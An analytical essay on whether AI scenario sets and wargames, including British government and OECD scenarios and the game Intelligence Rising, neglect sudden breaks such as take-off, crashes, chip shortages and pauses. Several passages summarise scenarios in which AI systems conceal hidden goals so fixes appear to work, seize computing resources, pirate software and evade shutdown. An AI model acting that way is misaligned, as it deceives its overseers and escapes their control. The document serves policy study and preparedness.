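# Do scenario exercises about advanced AI neglect sudden breaks?

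## What counts as a sudden break, and what would it mean to neglect one?

In a scenario exercise, people prepare for the future by describing several ways it could unfold or by acting one out. Businesses, military planners and environmental policymakers have long used the method, and governments, AI companies and forecasting groups now use it to prepare for AI systems that match or exceed people at most mental work. Critics of scenario work in the older fields complain that it extends the present too smoothly and leaves out sudden breaks. Some readers of AI scenarios complain of the opposite, that they assume far more sudden change than the record supports. To judge either complaint, we need to define a sudden break and decide how much attention one deserves.

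### Scenarios, forecasts and games

A scenario is a coherent account of one way the future could unfold, written to help people prepare and usually given no probability. Writers usually publish three to six together as a scenario set. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), written for British policymakers, is a typical set of five. The office started from six critical uncertainties, which are factors it judged important and hard to predict, such as the pace of capability growth and the extent of cooperation between states, and combined them into contrasting stories. In Slow Burn, progress slows and AI disrupts less than people expected. In Take-Off, AI outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks by 2030. The office describes the five as "not predictions" and says that estimating their likelihood is outside the project's scope.

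A forecast gives a likelihood or a date, and events can show it to be wrong. A scenario that never happens may still have been worth writing if it helped a department find a hole in its plans. *Global Discontinuity* (2023), a critique of scenario work on society and the environment, gives the usual reasons for not giving scenarios probabilities. People know too little about the present state of the system, complex systems can reorganise in new ways, and the outcome depends on choices people have not yet made.

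The distinction between forecasts and scenarios is less clear in practice. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study from the American policy research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) recommend using forecasts to structure scenarios. They point out that defence planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on its odds. They also note that an official given only a forecast, such as a 20 per cent chance of some event, learns little about whether a given action would change that chance.

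In a tabletop exercise, people in assigned roles talk through their decisions as a simulated crisis unfolds, while the organisers introduce new events, called injects. A wargame adds opponents who move against each other, with rules or an umpire to settle the results, so the players can push events in directions the organisers never planned. A tabletop usually covers one future and requires many decisions in a few hours, whereas a written set covers several futures and requires none. Leaving out a sudden break is therefore a more serious omission in a set of five scenarios than in a single afternoon's game. The test for a game is whether any inject forces the players to depart from the plan they came with.

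### What a break is

A discontinuity, or break, is a sharp departure from the previous trend or structure. *Global Discontinuity* uses the word only for a significant shift in a system's structure and behavior, and excludes disturbances after which the system returns to its old path. In ordinary use, people also apply the word to rare events, surprising events, temporary shocks and progress that is simply fast.

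Whether an event counts as a sudden break depends on how it changes a trend, not on how unlikely it is. Futures researchers call an improbable event with large effects a wild card, but many wild cards don't break a trend. A fire at a leading chip factory would be unlikely and very expensive, yet the industry might be back on its old growth path two years later. A legislature's ban on large training runs would break the trend in their size, even if everyone knew the start date in advance.

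Whether a development is surprising depends on the observer's expectations. In January 2026, the best AI model could complete software tasks that take a human engineer about five hours, succeeding about half the time. The forecaster Ajeya Cotra's median prediction that month was that the best systems would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. Within weeks, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours, and Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, called the software forecasts "much too conservative". Cotra was well informed and still surprised, but whether the trend broke is a separate question that depends on the trend and the error bars.

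Temporary shocks are harder to set aside, because people in the middle of one cannot know whether it will pass. After the recession of 2008, many scenario analysts concluded that short-lived events would not much influence long-term patterns, and *Global Discontinuity* criticises that conclusion. Yet the paper's leading example of interrupted continuity is the COVID-19 pandemic, which by the paper's own definition counts as a break only to the extent that the changes lasted. The definition also does not settle which shocks deserve preparation, because one that passes in eighteen months can still do terrible damage.

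For AI, the most important confusion is between a sudden break and fast progress on an existing trend. When a quantity doubles at regular intervals, each doubling adds more than all the growth before it, so an agency that revises its plans every two years may experience steady exponential growth as a series of upheavals. Planners who keep falling behind such a trend need to extrapolate it properly and plan more often, whereas those worried about a break need a plan for the case where the extrapolation fails.

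There are at least two kinds of break. A curve can jump to a new level and then continue at its old rate, or it can change slope. Take-off, a rapid acceleration of AI capability that people usually attribute to AI doing AI research, is mainly a change of slope.

### Measuring a jump in years of progress

One way to size a jump is to ask how long the old trend would have needed to get there. Studies of past technological jumps use this unit. Suppose a quantity has a doubling time *d*, the trend predicts the value *ŷ* for today, and a new system reaches *y*. The jump is then worth

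*d* × log₂(*y* / *ŷ*)

of earlier progress. With a doubling time of six months, a system that reaches eight times the predicted value is three doublings ahead, so it delivers a year and a half of progress in one step. For a quantity that grows by a fixed amount each year, one divides the gap by the yearly gain. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, a forum note on Anthropic's recent models, does this with an index of capability that rises 29 points a year: gaps of 1.6 to 1.7 points between related models come to about three weeks.

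Any flaw in the underlying trend also affects the measure. If a field has barely moved in decades, a modest improvement will count as decades of progress, and a different starting year can make the same jump look smaller or larger. The measure also gives a change of slope a score of zero on the day it begins, because the lead builds up over time. If progress runs at *k* times its old rate, then after *t* years it is (*k* − 1) × *t* years ahead of the old trend. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports an estimate of *k* from METR, a nonprofit research institute in Berkeley that tests AI systems. METR estimated that capabilities at Anthropic have recently grown roughly twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a range of about 1.3 to 3 times. At twice the old rate, a year of work yields an extra year of progress; across the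 range, the extra runs from under four months to two years. dprkay found that a jump combined with a steeper slope fitted the Anthropic data quite well, so the two shapes can be hard to tell apart while they are happening.

The unit also works for the largest breaks people discuss. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* mentions economic models in which automated AI research compresses many years of progress at the current rate into months.

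### A 180-fold rise that may contain no break

According to the British scenarios report, the length of software tasks that leading AI models can complete about half the time grew from roughly 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026. The figures come from METR, whose *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR times skilled people on a suite of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and has AI models attempt the same tasks several times. It then fits a curve of each model's success rate against human completion time and finds the task length at which the predicted success rate is 50 per cent. This "time horizon" measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long a model can work unattended, and the Government Office for Science adds that it does not imply equal autonomy in other kinds of work.

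Twelve hours is 720 minutes, or 180 times four minutes. A 180-fold increase takes about 7.5 doublings, which over 23 months is one about every three months. If growth ran at that rate throughout, every point would lie on a straight line on a logarithmic chart, and the years-of-progress measure would be zero at each one, so even a rise this large would not count as a sudden break.

METR's own series supports the size of the rise but makes the pace look less hectic. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, already had a time horizon of 4 minutes, so the British figure starts its clock after a year in which the leading value hardly moved. It also stops the clock on Claude Opus 4.6, an unusually high point. METR (2026), in a March note on modelling assumptions, recalculated that model's result using only tasks that had never been public, and the figure fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours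 11 minutes. The choice of endpoints changes the doubling time a good deal:

| Start | End (February 2026) | Growth | Time per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024, 4 minutes | 12 hours | 180-fold | 3.1 months |
| March 2023, 4 minutes | 12 hours | 180-fold | 4.7 months |
| March 2023, 4 minutes | 7 hours 11 minutes, private tasks only | 108-fold | 5.2 months |

The pace is slower still over a longer window. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the paper that introduced the measure, found a doubling about every seven months since 2019 and noted that the trend might have sped up since 2024. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) put the doubling time at around 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025, and saw no very large jumps in progress in 2025 up to August. The doubling time did shorten, so "one trend" is an approximation.

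A model that really did land three doublings above trend in February 2026 would have had a horizon of about 58 hours. Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, had a horizon of about 4.9 hours, according to the copy of METR's data in Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. At one doubling per 135 days, the trend from there reaches a little over 7 hours in February 2026. The model would therefore have delivered roughly thirteen months of progress in one step, and a ministry that expected that level of capability in the spring of 2027 would have faced it in February 2026.

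Opus 4.6, with a time horizon of 12 hours, was about three months ahead of the same trend line. But the 95 per cent confidence interval in METR's data runs from 5.3 to 60.6 hours, so the measurement is compatible with a slight lag, ordinary progress or a three-doubling break. The private-tasks figure of 7 hours 11 minutes is almost exactly on the line.

The evidence is generally better at establishing a trend than a sudden jump. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty in the human completion times. The doubling time moved by less than 10 per cent in every variation, but the horizons of individual models proved much less certain. In a January note for METR (2026), one of the original paper's main authors had already written that many people overstate the precision of the measurements. A trend draws on dozens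 of models, whereas a claimed jump may rest on one, usually the newest, which the task suite measures worst. The suite has no task longer than 30 hours, and METR regards measurements above 16 hours as unreliable, so it could not have confirmed a 58-hour model had one appeared. The full title of METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also describes those capabilities as "getting harder to measure".

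Even the choice of scale affects what looks like a jump. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) estimates how hard METR's tasks are for AI models and finds that difficulty barely rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. So moving from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Nearly three of the 7.5 doublings in the British example fall in that flat stretch. If a model's underlying ability improved steadily, a chart in hours would show a jump there that a chart of difficulty would not.

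### Three kinds of neglect

An exercise can neglect a break by omission, by underweighting or by inaction. Each requires different evidence, so evidence of one does not establish the others.

Omission is the easiest form of neglect to check, since anyone can read the set of scenarios. For example, *Global Discontinuity* reports that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change explicitly excluded "surprise" and "disaster" scenarios that already existed in the literature from its Special Report on Emissions Scenarios. The paper attributes such choices to a "continuity bias", a tendency to describe futures that grow smoothly out of the present.

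Underweighting means that a set of scenarios includes a break but gives it few pages, no numbers or little workshop time. *Global Discontinuity* finds this in almost all global scenarios, especially in their quantitative parts, where a narrative may allow for upheaval while the equations behind it project smooth change to the end of the century. The British set includes take-off as one of its five scenarios. Departments could still spend all their time on Augmented Growth, the scenario in which labour markets adapt and the economy booms, and the published document would not show it.

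Inaction means that people discuss the break, perhaps at length and with alarm, and then change nothing. Sarma and colleagues observe that decision-makers have historically underused forecasts. They propose explicit triggers for reassessment, such as the point at which AI systems can complete software projects of several weeks on their own. A trigger helps only if someone is watching for it and has the authority to act when it arrives. Evidence about inaction therefore has to come from outside the exercise, from budgets, contingency plans, delegated powers and response times. Response times bear directly on preparedness, the measurable ability to notice an event, decide and respond in time. Preparedness can also be better than the documents suggest, since an agency whose published scenarios omit a break may have a good unpublished plan for it.

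### How much attention is enough

"Too little weight" is a comparison, and the critic has to supply the other side of it. Expected loss, meaning probability multiplied by damage, is a natural place to start. Say a break has a 5 per cent chance and would cost ten times as much as the ordinary case. Setting the ordinary loss at 1, the break contributes 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 and the ordinary case contributes 0.95 × 1 = 0.95. The break then carries 0.5 out of 1.45, about a third of the total, though it will fail to happen nineteen times out of twenty. In general, a break with probability *p* and *m* times the ordinary loss has the share

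*pm* / (*pm* + 1 − *p*).

If a planner spent 5% of the available time on a sudden break because its probability was 5%, that would be about a seventh of the time this benchmark suggests.

The same calculation can also show that a scenario set gives a sudden break too much attention. If the probability is 0.5 per cent and the loss is still tenfold, the share drops below 5 per cent. A set of five equally treated scenarios that devotes one to the break would then give it four times the attention its share justifies. For a tenfold loss, equal treatment in a set of five is about right when the break has a chance of roughly 2.4 per cent. People who disagree about whether AI scenarios dwell too much or too little on sudden change often disagree about *p* and *m*, and most scenario sets don't state either value.

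Scenario writers can object that they left probabilities out for good reason, and that a made-up 5 per cent brings back false precision. This is a strong objection to any single number but a weaker one to a range, because anyone who divides time between scenarios implicitly assumes that some combinations of probability and damage are reasonable and others are not.

Expected loss is only a starting point, because the value of preparation also depends on how much it changes the outcome. With the same 5 per cent chance of a break and tenfold loss, a month of preparation might cut the ordinary loss by 20 per cent but the loss from the break by only 2 per cent, because nobody knows what would help. Counting the ordinary loss as 1, the month would reduce expected loss by 0.19 in the ordinary case and 0.01 in the break, so the break should get about a twentieth of the effort. But if whole departments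 already work on the ordinary case, another month might cut that loss by only 5 per cent and the loss from the neglected break by 20 per cent. The reductions would then be about 0.05 and 0.10, and the break should get two-thirds of the effort. Sarma and colleagues judge that planning for inconvenient scenarios often yields tools that also work in milder ones, so part of the effort spent on a break would be useful even if the break never came.

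## Which breaks do published AI scenarios include, and which do they leave out?

Published AI scenarios include more sudden breaks than critics suggest, but their writers favour some kinds over others. Two recent official sets, one from the British government and one from the OECD, each include one scenario driven by an AI take-off. The British scenarios also include market crashes and wars that disrupt chip supply, though these do surprisingly little damage. No one deliberately halts AI development in any of the British scenarios.

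### The main sets

Britain's Government Office for Science began its *AI 2030 Scenarios* as quick work for Britain's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, dated them January 2024 and published them in April 2025. In one of the five scenarios, Unpredictable Advanced AI, open-source developers surprise the large companies with cheap and highly capable AI agents. In AI Disrupts the Workforce, narrower systems automate jobs and provoke a backlash. In AI "Wild West", criminals and hostile states misuse a wide range of moderately capable systems. In Advanced AI on a Knife Edge, a large company launches what seems to be artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most cognitive work. In AI Disappoints, progress is slow and investors leave.

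The Government Office for Science replaced these with its current five scenarios in June 2026. Besides Slow Burn, Augmented Growth and Take-Off, they include Open Frontier, in which progress slows and freely downloadable models nearly catch up with the best commercial ones. In Transformation Economy, progress continues and pushes unemployment to recession levels.

*Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), written for the OECD, describes four scenarios in which progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. It defines each by what AI can do in 2030, scored on nine scales such as language, creativity and physical manipulation. It also sketches eight variants, including "Forgetful AI" and "Superintelligence". The variants are mostly different profiles of ability, so the set describes where AI might end up in more detail than the events that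 might take it there.

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a Brussels think tank, published five scenarios with ten endings in July 2025. It took a template for testing AI trajectories against outside shocks from RAND's *Emerging Technology Beyond 2035*. It took the idea that geopolitics and supply bottlenecks can speed up or hold back the spread of a technology from Shell's energy scenarios. CFG also asked whether the AI boom could stall. The World Economic Forum's *Four Futures for Jobs in the New Economy* has a simpler design that crosses AI advancement with trends in workers' skills to produce four futures for 2030. Because the design has only those two axes, a war or a crash can appear only as a detail within one of the four futures.

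The table below compares the two British sets with the OECD's definitions of its four scenarios. A break "drives" a scenario if removing it would change how things stand in 2030.

| Break | Britain, January 2024 | Britain, June 2026 | OECD, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI take-off | Wild card; a looming threat in Knife Edge | Drives Take-Off | Drives Progress Accelerates |
| Abrupt halt in AI progress | No, only slow progress in AI Disappoints | No, only a slowdown in two scenarios | Drives Progress Stalls |
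| Market crash | Drives AI Disappoints | Detail in two scenarios | Outside the definitions |
| War or chip-supply failure | Drives Unpredictable Advanced AI | Drives Open Frontier | Outside the definitions |
| Major AI accident | Drives Unpredictable Advanced AI, together with misuse | Drives Augmented Growth, but has already happened; detail in Open Frontier | Outside the definitions |
| Political reversal or deliberate pause | No pause; a question for readers in Knife Edge | No pause; state control of AI companies is a detail in Take-Off | Outside the definitions |
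| Sudden beneficial breakthrough | Drives Knife Edge | Follows from AI progress in three scenarios | Outside the definitions |

This is an illustrative reading of a few documents, none of them American or Chinese, and another reader might mark some cells differently. A systematic count would need many more scenario sets and several people marking them independently.

Agreement between the British and OECD sets is also weaker evidence than it seems, because some of the same people worked on both. The OECD paper's lead author, Hamish Hobbs, was an outside expert who reviewed or advised on the British set of 2026. The AI Security Institute, a British government body, helped produce that set, and one of its staff contributed to the OECD paper. According to the OECD's *Venture capital investments in artificial intelligence through 2025*, the four trajectories then fed into the International AI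 Safety Report 2026. An omission shared by both sets could therefore spread widely.

### Take-off moved from the margins to the plot

In January 2024 the Government Office for Science mentioned take-off mainly as a wild card. It listed ten wild cards, two for each critical uncertainty, and called them "possible, but not likely" by 2030. One was superintelligence, in which an AI system repeatedly improves itself until it outperforms all humans at all tasks. The office acknowledged that people dispute whether this could happen, but it made an informal version of the expected-loss argument, that the impact might be large enough to justify considering it.

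Among the five main stories, Knife Edge came closest to including a sudden break. Its AGI-like system may be capable of rapid self-improvement, but existing safety mechanisms are still containing it when the story ends. Some of the experts the office consulted thought even this was implausible by 2030.

Twenty-nine months later, the office based a whole scenario on the mechanism. In Take-Off, AI systems automate AI research and trigger rapid recursive improvement, so the leading systems surpass human experts from 2029. They have also acquired hidden goals during training and control critical systems. This is slightly less extreme than the old wild card, in which AI surpassed everyone at everything, but it is plainly a change of slope. Both recent sets of scenarios therefore include at least this break.

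Most of the other wild cards of 2024 were gradual changes: people become less sociable as they turn to AI for company, a movement to avoid AI grows, and states come to depend on technology companies. The clearest exception was a leak of a leading company's models, which would give any competent user a powerful system overnight.

The 2026 edition has no list of wild cards. Instead, the Government Office for Science encourages departments to devise their own shocks by considering that a policy might fail, a trend might stop, or something unexpected might happen. It gives one example of each, and its example of an unexpected event is universal support for industry safety standards. A department that wants to rehearse its response to a stolen model or a sudden loss of chips therefore has to write the event itself.

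### "Continued" progress could be slower than the trend

Readers are likely to treat the middle scenarios as the ordinary case. In Progress Continues, Hobbs and colleagues expect AI systems in 2030 to perform many professional computer tasks that might take a person a month. In the middle British trajectory, which covers Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy, systems complete tasks that could take a month or longer.

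For software, a scenario that reaches one-month tasks only in 2030 describes a considerable slowdown. A working month is about 167 hours, which is 14 times the 12-hour time horizon of February 2026, or 3.8 doublings. At the British evidence annex's doubling time of about seven months, the trend reaches a month in the spring of 2028. At one doubling every 135 days, the estimate for 2025 mentioned earlier, it reaches a month in the summer of 2027.

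The scenario writers have a reasonable defence, since reliable work across many professions is a much more demanding standard than METR's time horizon. The Government Office for Science says it did not simply extrapolate from any one benchmark. The defence is weaker for departments that deal mostly with software, such as those responsible for cyberattacks. If they plan around the middle scenarios, the existing trend could come as a shock.

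### A halt appears in one set, at a level AI has already passed

In one of the OECD scenarios, Progress Stalls, the rapid gains of recent years stop completely. AI in 2030 can do roughly what it could do when Hobbs and colleagues gathered their evidence. Businesses keep finding uses for existing systems, but the systems still need detailed prompting and human review.

That evidence ends in October 2025, and the paper came out in February 2026. By then, METR's time horizon had more than doubled since November. So, at least for software, AI had not stopped at its October 2025 level by the time most people could read the paper. It could still stop improving later, at a higher level. The useful part of the scenario is the stop, and each new edition could raise the level at which it happens.

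The 2026 British set has no equivalent. Each scenario has a score from 1 to 5 on every critical uncertainty, and even a 1 for capability means systems "substantially more capable than those available today". Two scenarios get that score, and in both, progress only slows after 2028. The office explained that AI is unlikely to disappoint conclusively, because companies could find new ways to package and use existing systems even without radical improvements.

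AI gets better in all five scenarios. This may well be right as a forecast, but it leaves the stress test without a case in which AI doesn't improve. If a department's budget assumes that better AI will cut the cost of processing claims by 2029, for example, none of the scenarios tests what happens to the budget without that improvement.

### Crashes and wars do limited damage

In AI Disappoints, accuracy problems delay several prominent AI systems, investors pull out, and an "AI bust" in 2025 causes a brief financial crisis. Many start-ups fail, and the loss of money and confidence holds AI back for years.

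The crash is milder in the 2026 set, where both slowdown scenarios include a market correction in 2028. In Slow Burn, credit and business investment contract and many start-ups collapse, but Britain avoids a recession and the market has mostly recovered by 2030. In Open Frontier, the correction happens because cheap open models undercut the leading companies.

The crash is mild because the Government Office for Science thinks a downturn is unlikely to be as severe as the 2008 crash. It argues in the report's evidence annex that real capital investment, often paid for out of retained earnings, supports the high prices of AI shares. People can reasonably disagree about that. But even if a mild crash is the most likely, scenarios built to test plans should arguably include a severe one too, because a department can cope with a mild correction by doing very little.

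Both British reports stress how concentrated chipmaking is, with Taiwan making more than 90 per cent of the most advanced chips. In the 2024 set, a conflict causes a "GPU crunch", a shortage of the processors that AI companies use for training. In response, open-source researchers turn to methods that need less computing power, which leads to their surprise breakthrough. This break is well constructed because one shock causes another of a different kind.

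In Open Frontier, conflict in East Asia constrains the supply of computing power and slows progress. Businesses switch to open models that need less of it, so the shortage does not significantly limit adoption. Neither set of scenarios includes a year-long halt in chip deliveries or a shortage that starts with a natural disaster. The 2024 report describes a precedent in its evidence chapter but does not use it in a scenario. The 2011 earthquake and tsunami in Japan affected a quarter of the world's silicon wafer production and closed several chip factories for months.

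### Accidents happen offstage

In Unpredictable Advanced AI, accidents and malicious attacks both follow the open-source breakthrough. AI agents pirate software and seize computing resources to complete their tasks, and by 2030 intelligence services learn of terrorist groups using the tools to develop biological weapons. The large companies catch up within a few weeks, but the damage starts before they do. A government that needs months to agree on a response would act only after the episode was over.

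The accidents in the 2026 set are harder to rehearse. In Augmented Growth, dangerous incidents have already happened by 2030, leading developers to improve safety and governments to start cooperating. The scenario describes this recovery but gives almost no detail about the incidents. Open Frontier devotes a few sentences to rogue systems that cause service outages, gather resources and evade shutdown. In Take-Off, the leading system conceals its goals, so incidents appear isolated and fixes appear to work. Possible devastation appears in a short outlook to 2040, after the main story ends.

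The outlooks to 2040 include other sudden events. In the Slow Burn outlook, slow progress could leave institutions unprepared for a later breakthrough. In the Transformation Economy outlook, fully automated AI research might suddenly produce vastly superhuman systems. A department would have to act at these moments, but each gets only a few lines.

Every dated break in the 2026 report falls in 2028 or later, so a department that took up the scenarios in June 2026 would find no dated break for at least the first eighteen months. The 2024 set put its turning points much earlier. Each story came with a list of events in 2025 that had led to it, and about a third of the fifteen events across the lists were abrupt, such as the bust and the GPU crunch. The new format has no such lists, so readers get less help in imagining how a break would begin.

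### No one stops AI on purpose

Neither British set of scenarios contains a deliberate pause, partly because both exclude new UK government policies. The office left these out so that departments could add a policy to each scenario and see what difference it made. This is sensible, since a scenario in which Britain had already solved the problem would be a poor way to test solutions.

Most of the experts the office consulted thought that good outcomes would require government action. Because the rule excluded such action, the office deliberately included no largely favourable scenario in the first set and described a positive future separately.

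But the rule covers only Britain, so it cannot explain why the United States, China or an angry public never stops AI development. The 2026 report's evidence annex makes a broader assumption, that regulation, redistribution and public backlash have not prevented the course of events in any scenario. Public anger is still common in the scenarios. Populist parties campaign against AI in Slow Burn and Transformation Economy, and mass protests take place in Take-Off. In Transformation Economy, AI has become the decisive political issue, which would normally lead to some large political change, but none occurs.

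Governments do make drastic moves in Take-Off. China has nationalised its AI industry, and the leading American companies have merged into a partnership with their government. Both moves serve the race to build more powerful systems. The 2024 set includes a question for readers of Knife Edge about how anyone could pause a system on which society had come to depend. Outside the official sets, one of the two endings of the American scenario *AI 2027* does result from a decision to slow down.

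The scenarios with more adoption also assume that Britain keeps its access to leading AI models, which bears directly on British planning. In Take-Off, Britain and its intelligence allies get limited access some months after the American government does, and the possibility of tighter restrictions again appears only in the outlook to 2040. The scenarios therefore leave out a sudden cut-off, although the rule about British policy wouldn't exclude one, since it would be a foreign decision.

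### What the revision gained and lost

The office kept its method for the second set, including the way it reduced many combinations of uncertainties to five stories. It rewrote the scenarios themselves and published a comparison of old and new. The scores for capability and use show the main changes:

| January 2024 | Capability | Use | June 2026 | Capability | Adoption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
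| AI Disappoints | 1 | 2 | Slow Burn | 1 | 1 |
| AI "Wild West" | 3 | 3 | Open Frontier | 1 | 3 |
| AI Disrupts the Workforce | 4 | 3 | Transformation Economy | 3 | 5 |
| Advanced AI on a Knife Edge | 5 | 5 | Take-Off | 5 | 4 |
| Unpredictable Advanced AI | 5 | 2 | Merged into Take-Off | | |
| No equivalent | | | Augmented Growth | 3 | 4 |

The scores are relative to the AI of the time, so a score of 3 in 2026 represents much more capable systems than a 3 in 2024.

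Augmented Growth is the clearest improvement. The office added it to give a more balanced picture of risks and opportunities, and it shows departments a future in which AI is powerful, mostly safe and good for wages. Take-Off is also more definite than Knife Edge, which left readers unsure whether its system was dangerous.

The office justified merging Unpredictable Advanced AI into Take-Off on the grounds that both concerned AI that escapes control. But the merger dropped a break in who holds the technology. In the older scenario, a loose group of developers overtook the largest companies without warning. In Take-Off, a government-backed partnership has the most capable systems, and notable developers have stopped releasing open models. Open models do catch up in Open Frontier, but gradually, while progress slows. None of the 2026 scenarios includes a sudden advance that anyone can download.

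The merger also removed the one scenario that combined very capable AI with low adoption. In the 2026 set, every scenario with a capability score of 3 or more has an adoption score of at least 4. As a result, no scenario describes a public that abruptly turns away from a technology that works. The Government Office for Science acknowledges that powerful AI could coexist with low adoption, for instance because of legal barriers or a lack of trust, but treats this as a limitation for readers to bear in mind.

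The office often used historical comparisons to set the pace of adoption. AI spreads at about the pace of electrification in Slow Burn, of the internet in Open Frontier and of smartphones in Augmented Growth. In the other two scenarios, it spreads faster than any earlier technology. Adoption rises in all five, without a sharp fall.

Users can narrow a scenario set further. When the Department of Health and Social Care adapted the 2026 scenarios, it treated advanced AI as a given, kept only Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off, and extended each to test the health system under more extreme conditions. This was a defensible way to study how hospitals might cope with powerful AI, and it kept the break that makes AI more powerful. But the two scenarios it dropped were the only ones with a slowdown, a market correction or a war that cuts the supply of computing power, which would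 make AI scarcer or leave it less capable than people expected.

### AI companies assume continuity

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a paper by Google DeepMind researchers, explicitly assumes "approximate continuity", meaning that general AI capability will not make large jumps as long as inputs such as computing power and research effort grow gradually. The paper concedes that if AI went in one step from today's chatbots to systems that made all human work obsolete, some serious problem would probably take everyone by surprise. The researchers' approach depends on testing safety methods on each generation of AI and correcting mistakes before the next, and a large jump would leave no intermediate generation to learn from.

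The assumption does not limit how fast AI can progress in calendar time. The same researchers find it plausible that AI systems will automate research and start a runaway feedback loop, leaving people very little time to notice problems. They therefore try to prepare for progress to accelerate, even sharply, while assuming that it will not make a large jump.

OpenAI took a similar position in its 2025 statement *How We Think About Safety and Alignment*. The company once expected AGI to arrive at a single, discontinuous moment, but it now regards the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems. When it expected a discontinuity, it treated fairly weak systems with great caution, and in 2019 it initially held back its language model GPT-2. It now argues that if progress is continuous, the way to make the next system safe is to release the current one and learn from it.

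This assumption is practical for a developer, which can measure its own inputs and compare each new system with the last. Relying on it is also risky, because lessons from the current system will be least useful when the next one is most different. The assumption is less reassuring for governments. If automated research multiplied a company's research effort within a few months, capability could rise smoothly relative to that effort, but officials who saw only the released products would still see a large jump in capability between one planning meeting and the next.

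## Do live AI exercises confront players with sudden breaks?

Most live AI exercises include at least one sudden break, and players sometimes create breaks that the written scenario sets leave out. In published games, people playing governments and companies have paused AI development, seized Taiwan's chip factories and stolen a rival's most advanced research. Depending on the exercise, such events come from the players, the judge or a script the organisers wrote beforehand.

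### How a game turns decisions into events

The organisers describe an opening situation and give each player a role, such as president or head of an AI company. Players negotiate, choose their actions and report them. Someone then decides what those actions caused and describes the new situation, which completes a turn. Injects usually arrive with the new description, as news reports or intelligence briefings. After the last turn, the organisers reveal anything they kept hidden, and everyone discusses what they did and why.

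In a small tabletop exercise, the judge is usually the facilitator, who runs the session. Large wargames often have a separate group of judges, called a white cell. Judges have a lot of power over breaks. If a player blockades Taiwan, the judge decides whether chip deliveries stop for a month or for two years. A judge can also rule out a break that the players have fairly achieved. The best-known complaint about the American wargame Millennium Challenge 2002 is that this happened.

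Some organisers ask players for unlikely moves. Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox (2020), in *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play*, advised players to make about one action in ten something they thought only 10 per cent likely. This is sensible, because a long run of likely moves is itself unlikely. If each of forty independent decisions had a 10 per cent chance of going an unexpected way, the chance of no surprises would be about 1.5 per cent.

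### In Intelligence Rising, players cause most of the breaks

Avin and colleagues described an early version of Intelligence Rising, a game about the race to build AI as transformative as farming or the steam engine. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) reports on 43 games held between September 2020 and July 2024, with almost 200 hours of play.

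Four teams usually represent the American and Chinese governments and two technology companies. Each turn covers about two years. Every team invents two policy actions per turn and commits to them without seeing what the others have chosen. It also divides its AI "talent", which stands for researchers, data and computing power, between research projects. Teams can keep their actions secret. Each team's scores for soft power, hard power, cyber power and budget affect whether its actions succeed.

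Capability advances through a technology tree, a chart of possible technologies in which each unlocks the next. The later version has two lanes, one for language and one for systems that learn by acting in complex environments, and four levels, with transformative AI at the top. In the 2020 version, a team rolled one die for each unit of talent it gave a project. If any six meant success, four dice would succeed 52 per cent of the time and twelve dice 89 per cent, so a team that kept recruiting would advance fairly reliably. Bad luck can delay an advance, but no team can skip a level. The CSER page *Intelligence Rising*, from the Cambridge research centre that helped create the game, describes its subject as the "gradual development of AI".

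Players can fail, because a team that deploys the most advanced AI must roll to find out whether it is safe. Several teams often do so on the final turn. Each rolls separately, and one unsafe system leads to a bad ending for everyone. If each system had a 70 per cent chance of being safe, two teams would both succeed 49 per cent of the time, and three teams would all succeed 34 per cent of the time. In almost every game, the facilitator offered the deploying team a chance to delay, and no team took it. In some games, however, players agreed to pause before the top level, which often led to better outcomes.

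Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe the "potential for unexpected crises to dramatically alter AI trajectories" as a recurring theme. Their detailed results support this most strongly for crises that players cause. Teams frequently discovered late in the game that a rival had stolen their research, which could upset the race within a single turn. In quite a few games, the side that was behind attacked the leader to stop it from finishing. In about a third of the most recent games, competition for computing power led China to invade Taiwan and seize its chip factories.

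The results support it less well for shocks from outside. Disruptions to the chip supply slowed AI but did not stop it, much as in the British scenarios. That result depends partly on the judges' assumption that a new factory in Arizona would be producing chips in 2026 or 2027. Gruetzemacher and colleagues later noted that the date had moved to 2028, so a real disruption could be worse. They also used outside start-ups as shock events, but these never affected the larger story, even though real start-ups were producing some of the leading AI systems.

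The rules shaped another main finding, that governments react slowly. The designers intended companies to race ahead and create problems unless governments acted early, and a government with two actions every two years can't do much. Global stability typically fell from 7 out of 10 to 2 or 3 by the fourth turn. Real governments may react this slowly, but the game isn't independent evidence that they do.

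### Sometimes everyone knows the break is coming

The AI Futures Project, the nonprofit behind *AI 2027*, built its tabletop exercise around take-off. Its request for developers, *Help the AI 2027 team make an online AGI wargame*, describes people playing roles such as the American president, China and the head of a leading AI company. In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, Adler describes a session with about a dozen players. Each 30-minute round represented a few months, and AI capability accelerated at the pace forecast in *AI 2027*.

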